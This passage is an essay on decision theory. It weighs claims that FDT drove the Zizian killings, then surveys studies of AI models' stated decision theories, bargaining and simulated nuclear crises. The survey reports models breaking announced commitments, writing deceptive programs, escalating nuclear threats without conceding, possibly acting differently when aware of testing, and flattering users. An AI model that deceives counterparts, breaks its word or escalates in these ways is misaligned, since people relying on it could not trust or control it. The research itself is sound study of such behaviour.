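In the most recent development, Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota would represent herself in her federal case.

ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) sets out the prosecutor's case against Zajko. He says recordings show her arriving at the house with at least one other person, bullet evidence from the house matches casings from her garden in Vermont, and her phone held a list of mistakes made in the killings. He admits there is no "smoking gun", and he doesn't know who else took part. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

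The claim that decision theory was to blame appears in the LessWrong post that turned Mechanical Blackmail into a lethal curse. The post describes a kind of problem on which FDT supposedly fails, names it after Ziz, and says that several highly intelligent people have killed themselves or got themselves killed because of the theory. According to the post, this could happen when a person comes to think of himself as one agent spread across many possible worlds and treats every threat as a test of what all his versions would do. He no longer sees his death in this world as the end, and dying for the policy feels heroic. The author admits to still using a modified form of this outlook.

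The post describes a possible path from the theory to self-destruction, but offers no letters, messages or testimony showing that anyone in the group followed it. Several steps in that path don't come from FDT. The theory doesn't require believing that other possible worlds are real, and under it an agent's death is a loss like any other. It also doesn't recommend resisting the police as a general rule, because officers carry out most arrests whether or not they expect resistance. Refusing to submit therefore rarely prevents an arrest and may get someone killed.

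The allegations about the Zajko killings fit the theory even less well. The prosecutor said Rita Zajko had texted her daughter a few hours earlier to apologise for the rift between them. An apology isn't a threat, and FDT gives no reason to answer an apology with violence. ABC News reported that the prosecutor told a press conference he couldn't work out what had led to the killings.

Other explanations also have little direct evidence behind them:

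- **Ideology.** Ramer writes that members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Many people hold strong views on these subjects without harming anyone.
- **Group pressure.** Authorities describe LaSota as the leader, and the Pennsylvania prosecutor says that Zajko didn't act alone. Neither fact shows that anyone pressed another member to commit a crime.
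- **Isolation.** Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year before they died. Little is known about how much contact the others had with people outside the group.
- **Drugs.** The possession charges date from February 2025, after all six deaths, and don't show that drugs affected anyone's behaviour in them.
- **Mental illness.** In the federal gun case, a judge granted a request from LaSota's lawyers for a competency evaluation. Such an evaluation asks whether a defendant can understand the case and take part in her defence, so ordering one doesn't establish an illness.

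These explanations could also combine. In an isolated group, a theory might give members a justification for acts that other pressures had already pushed them toward. The theory could then have contributed to the violence even if no competent reading of it recommends killing anyone. Even if such people misunderstood FDT, that wouldn't show it is safe for bounded agents, because a correct theory would still be dangerous if people often misapplied it with fatal results.

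One group isn't enough to tell how often that happens. The Zizians attracted attention because people died, and few would have noticed anyone who studied the same ideas and harmed nobody. To estimate the theory's effect, someone would have to compare its followers with similar people who had never encountered it, and no one has. The trials may at least provide better evidence about this group. If messages written before a killing gave decision theory as the reason, they would be much stronger evidence than a plausible story told afterwards.

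## What language models endorse and how they bargain

Language models make it easier to compare followers of different decision theories, because researchers can ask one model the same question thousands of times and retrain a copy of it to reason differently. So far, researchers have mostly asked models which theory they prefer. Other studies have tested how models bargain and respond to threats, usually without asking about decision theory.

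### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

The main test set is DTBench, which the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test ability, such as whether the model can identify what CDT would recommend in a given case. The other 130 have no agreed answer and test attitude, such as whether the model would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Without this separation, a model that misunderstood a problem could appear to favor whichever theory matched its answer.

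A sample ability question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask would help an EDT agent, which takes both boxes if it can see the million but only one if it can't. A sample attitude question is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

In the first results, from 2024, models with higher ability scores more often gave the answers EDT favours. The best models have since come close to a perfect ability score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98 percent of the ability questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for random guessing.

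Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, confirms the 2024 pattern for recent Claude models. These models also agreed with EDT more often when they used more computing time per answer. But when Anthropic examined Mythos 5's reasoning, FDT described its choices better than EDT did. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always followed their shared recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not with EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. No expert has checked whether the model applied FDT correctly.

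One of those 10 cases was XOR blackmail with a demand for $100 million, which Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and noted which answer they considered correct. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. Because Mythos 5 recalled the published answer, its refusal doesn't show that it would refuse a similar letter at work.

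DTBench scores attitudes only by agreement with EDT and CDT, so it often can't separate FDT from EDT. Cooper examined the questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. Seventeen of these had no confounding factor, and on 13 of the 17 EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so Opus departed from FDT on those as well. The confounded questions can lower a model's EDT score for reasons unrelated to its views on decision theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but an EDT supporter might also think no warning was required.

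### Training a model against copies of itself

A model's attitude can change as a side effect of training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn high grades. In each game, Kimi played against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Each got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

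Kimi answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then favoured answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 14 of the 16 cooperate:

- Each cooperator meets 13 cooperators and 2 defectors, and averages (13 − 2)/15 ≈ 0.73.
- Each defector meets 14 cooperators and 1 defector, and averages 28/15 ≈ 1.87.
- The average for the whole group is 0.875.

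Training therefore makes defection more likely, as it does in every group that contains both kinds of answer. Once all 16 defect, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated. The grading compares each answer with the others while holding those others fixed, just as CDT holds the twin's choice fixed.

The experimenters used 32 prompts and trained for 70 steps. In one prompt, two market stalls run by the same model must each hold or slash their price. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi still identified the prisoner's dilemma.

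After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench, 24 of its 130 attitude answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Most of the others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract, so the change extended well beyond the games in training.

In the same note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory in 100 of 100 samples. A commenter doubted that such answers express a real preference, arguing that people who ask about a theory this obscure usually like it, and that models tell users what they expect them to want to hear. Kimi's answers also depended on the wording. Before training, it never called cooperating with a twin irrational, and afterwards it did so in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether the forum LessWrong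 recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered "no" every time, both before and after training.

The experimenters claim only that the effect is possible. They chose a simple set-up that made it easy to detect, and think companies are very unlikely to train their products on games that resemble the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. More varied training with several agents may push models towards CDT much less strongly, though there could also be much more of it. Later training might also easily reverse the effect. If a company instead rewarded the whole team for its total score, cooperation would be rewarded more than defection.

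Defecting against a copy doesn't always show support for CDT either. Two instances of a model can choose differently because each samples its answer at random. With the payoffs in this experiment, EDT recommends cooperating only if the twin will make the same choice more than three quarters of the time. If Kimi thought every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely for itself, it should expect its twin to match it only two thirds of the time, so EDT would also recommend defecting.

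### Cooperation, demands and broken promises

Models differ much more in how often they cooperate than in how hard they bargain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 826,990 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People who play the game once cooperate about 37 percent of the time.

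In bargaining games, by contrast, the models demanded between 32 and 51 percent of the total on average, and the more cooperative models did not demand less. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games, where people offer about 40 percent. These demands are much milder than the 90 percent in the earlier demand game. But the models were dividing an abstract prize with an obvious even split, like the 12 euros in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, so the results don't show what models would do if they disagreed about what was fair.

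The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is more revealing, because nobody can punish a defection afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A CDT agent that cares only about its own score would defect in the last round, as Gemini did. An FDT agent would cooperate if it thought the other player was reasoning the same way. A model trained to be kind would also cooperate, as would one that hadn't thought about the game ending. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it hadn't thought about the game ending.

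These habits also change from one release to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. A company that replaced a model with its successor could unintentionally get one that negotiates very differently.

Whether models keep their word depends heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke commitments they had announced, over ten rounds with groups made up of a single model. The table gives the average percentage broken:

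| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol (avoiding a crowded bar) | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29 | 62 | 66 |

Llama broke nearly all its commitments in two of these games and a tenth of them in another. Within a single game, where players could contribute to a shared fund, GPT broke 97 percent of its commitments in the first round and 5 percent in the last. An opponent who had watched one of these models in one game would have little idea whether to believe it in the next. A model's announced policy of refusing threats would be no easier to believe, so the policy would give little of the protection that FDT promises.

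Models may be able to trust each other more if each has evidence of how the other reasons. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the share of DTBench questions that two models answer alike as one measure of similarity, and finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. With Kimi's payoffs, such a signal justifies cooperating only if it means that the other model will make the same choice in this game more than three quarters of the time. Matching questionnaire answers are weak evidence of that. An exploiter could learn to give the same answers as its target and then defect, much like the mutants that could invade Topper's simulated population by imitating the FDT signal.

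An agent that can read the other side's program is harder to fool. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write the programs for program games. Some models wrote cooperative programs, but others wrote programs that only maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcement and the action didn't have to match. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident.

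No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which models did 6.9 percent of the time. After a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the opponent de-escalated in only 25 percent of cases. After the use of battlefield nuclear weapons or a more severe action, it did so in 18 percent.

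This unwillingness to yield did little to make the models safer. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. Refusing to yield deters only opponents who foresee the refusal. The models tried to predict each other every turn, but they sometimes failed when it mattered most. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

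Restraint also did badly in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and followed through, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear strikes happened because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

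Claude came closest to using commitments strategically. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which made it seem reliable. At the nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced. In one game it argued that backing down would show every rival that pressure works. This argument resembles the case for an updateless policy of refusing threats, but a CDT agent that expected to meet more rivals would also make it.

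Payne suggests that the lack of concessions may be because training makes models better at escalating than at giving in, or because they regard any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scenarios could also have contributed, since some included a warning that a leader's country might lose its allies by backing down, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable. Gemini often called its unpredictability a strategic tool, but Claude also mentioned its unpredictable reputation when it played that leader. Some of what looks like a model's character may therefore come from the role it was assigned.

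Small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a language model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. Nine models advise the only country with nuclear weapons, which wins at once if it launches and can't suffer retaliation. As the title suggests, asking in Japanese made a strike recommendation less likely. Framing also mattered. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was part of a board game. A decision theory shouldn't give different advice because someone has translated the problem or called it a game.

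### Whether the endorsed theory predicts conduct

The Kimi experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to linking the theory a model endorses to how it behaves. It shows that training a model to defect can change the theory it endorses, but not that a model which endorses FDT will refuse blackmail or retaliate after a failed threat. The bargaining and crisis studies measured conduct without asking the models which theory they endorse, and mostly used different models from those that chose FDT in 100 of 100 samples. Cooperation changed so much between releases that results for GPT-5.2 may not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

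Commenters on the Kimi note asked for a benchmark of what models do in such problems, and one predicted that the choices of leading models would match their stated support for FDT. Another commenter, who helped develop DTBench, took the growing support for EDT as a sign that companies don't yet do much training that would push models towards CDT.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for a related weakness, in which models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements or fail to consider such improvements when they are relevant. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems. The tests would detect bad advice but wouldn't show which decision theory makes a model easier to exploit.

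No published experiment appears to vary a model's decision theory and then measure how much others can exploit it or how far it escalates. Experimenters could train three copies of the same model to follow CDT, EDT and FDT respectively, and give a fourth copy the same amount of unrelated training. Each copy would then face two kinds of threatener and be told truthfully which kind it had met. The first kind runs the copy in advance to see whether it would pay, and the second tosses a coin to decide whether to threaten.

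| Type of agent | Threatener who tests the agent first | Threatener who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | pays | pays |
| EDT | pays | pays |
| FDT | refuses | pays |
| merely stubborn | refuses | refuses |

The second column is needed because a model could refuse the first threatener simply because it tends to refuse any threat. Problems such as XOR blackmail could separate EDT from CDT. The experimenters would have to write new stories to avoid testing the models' memory of the literature, and they should also vary the language, role and deadline.

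The results would also depend on how consistently a model follows its theory. Suppose the first threatener demands 10 units, would destroy 50 if refused, and runs the model once. She makes the threat only if the model pays in that trial run. If it refuses with the same probability in the trial and in reality, its average losses are:

| How often the model refuses | How often she threatens it | Average loss |
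|---|---|---|
| always | never | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 75% | 25% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 15 |
| never | always | 10 |

A model that refuses half the time loses more than one that always pays, because it is often threatened and then often refuses. It would have to refuse more than three quarters of the time to gain from its policy. Training that only partly instils FDT could therefore leave a model worse off than one that follows CDT.

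The experimenters could test for extreme action by adapting the game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each period, two models choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. Each model does best by attacking alone and worst by being the only one attacked, and both prefer peace to attacking each other. The experimenters could let the victim strike back, make some reports of attacks false, and count how often each copy retaliated against an attack that never happened. They could then raise the rate of false reports to see whether the FDT copy became more cautious, as FDT implies it should.
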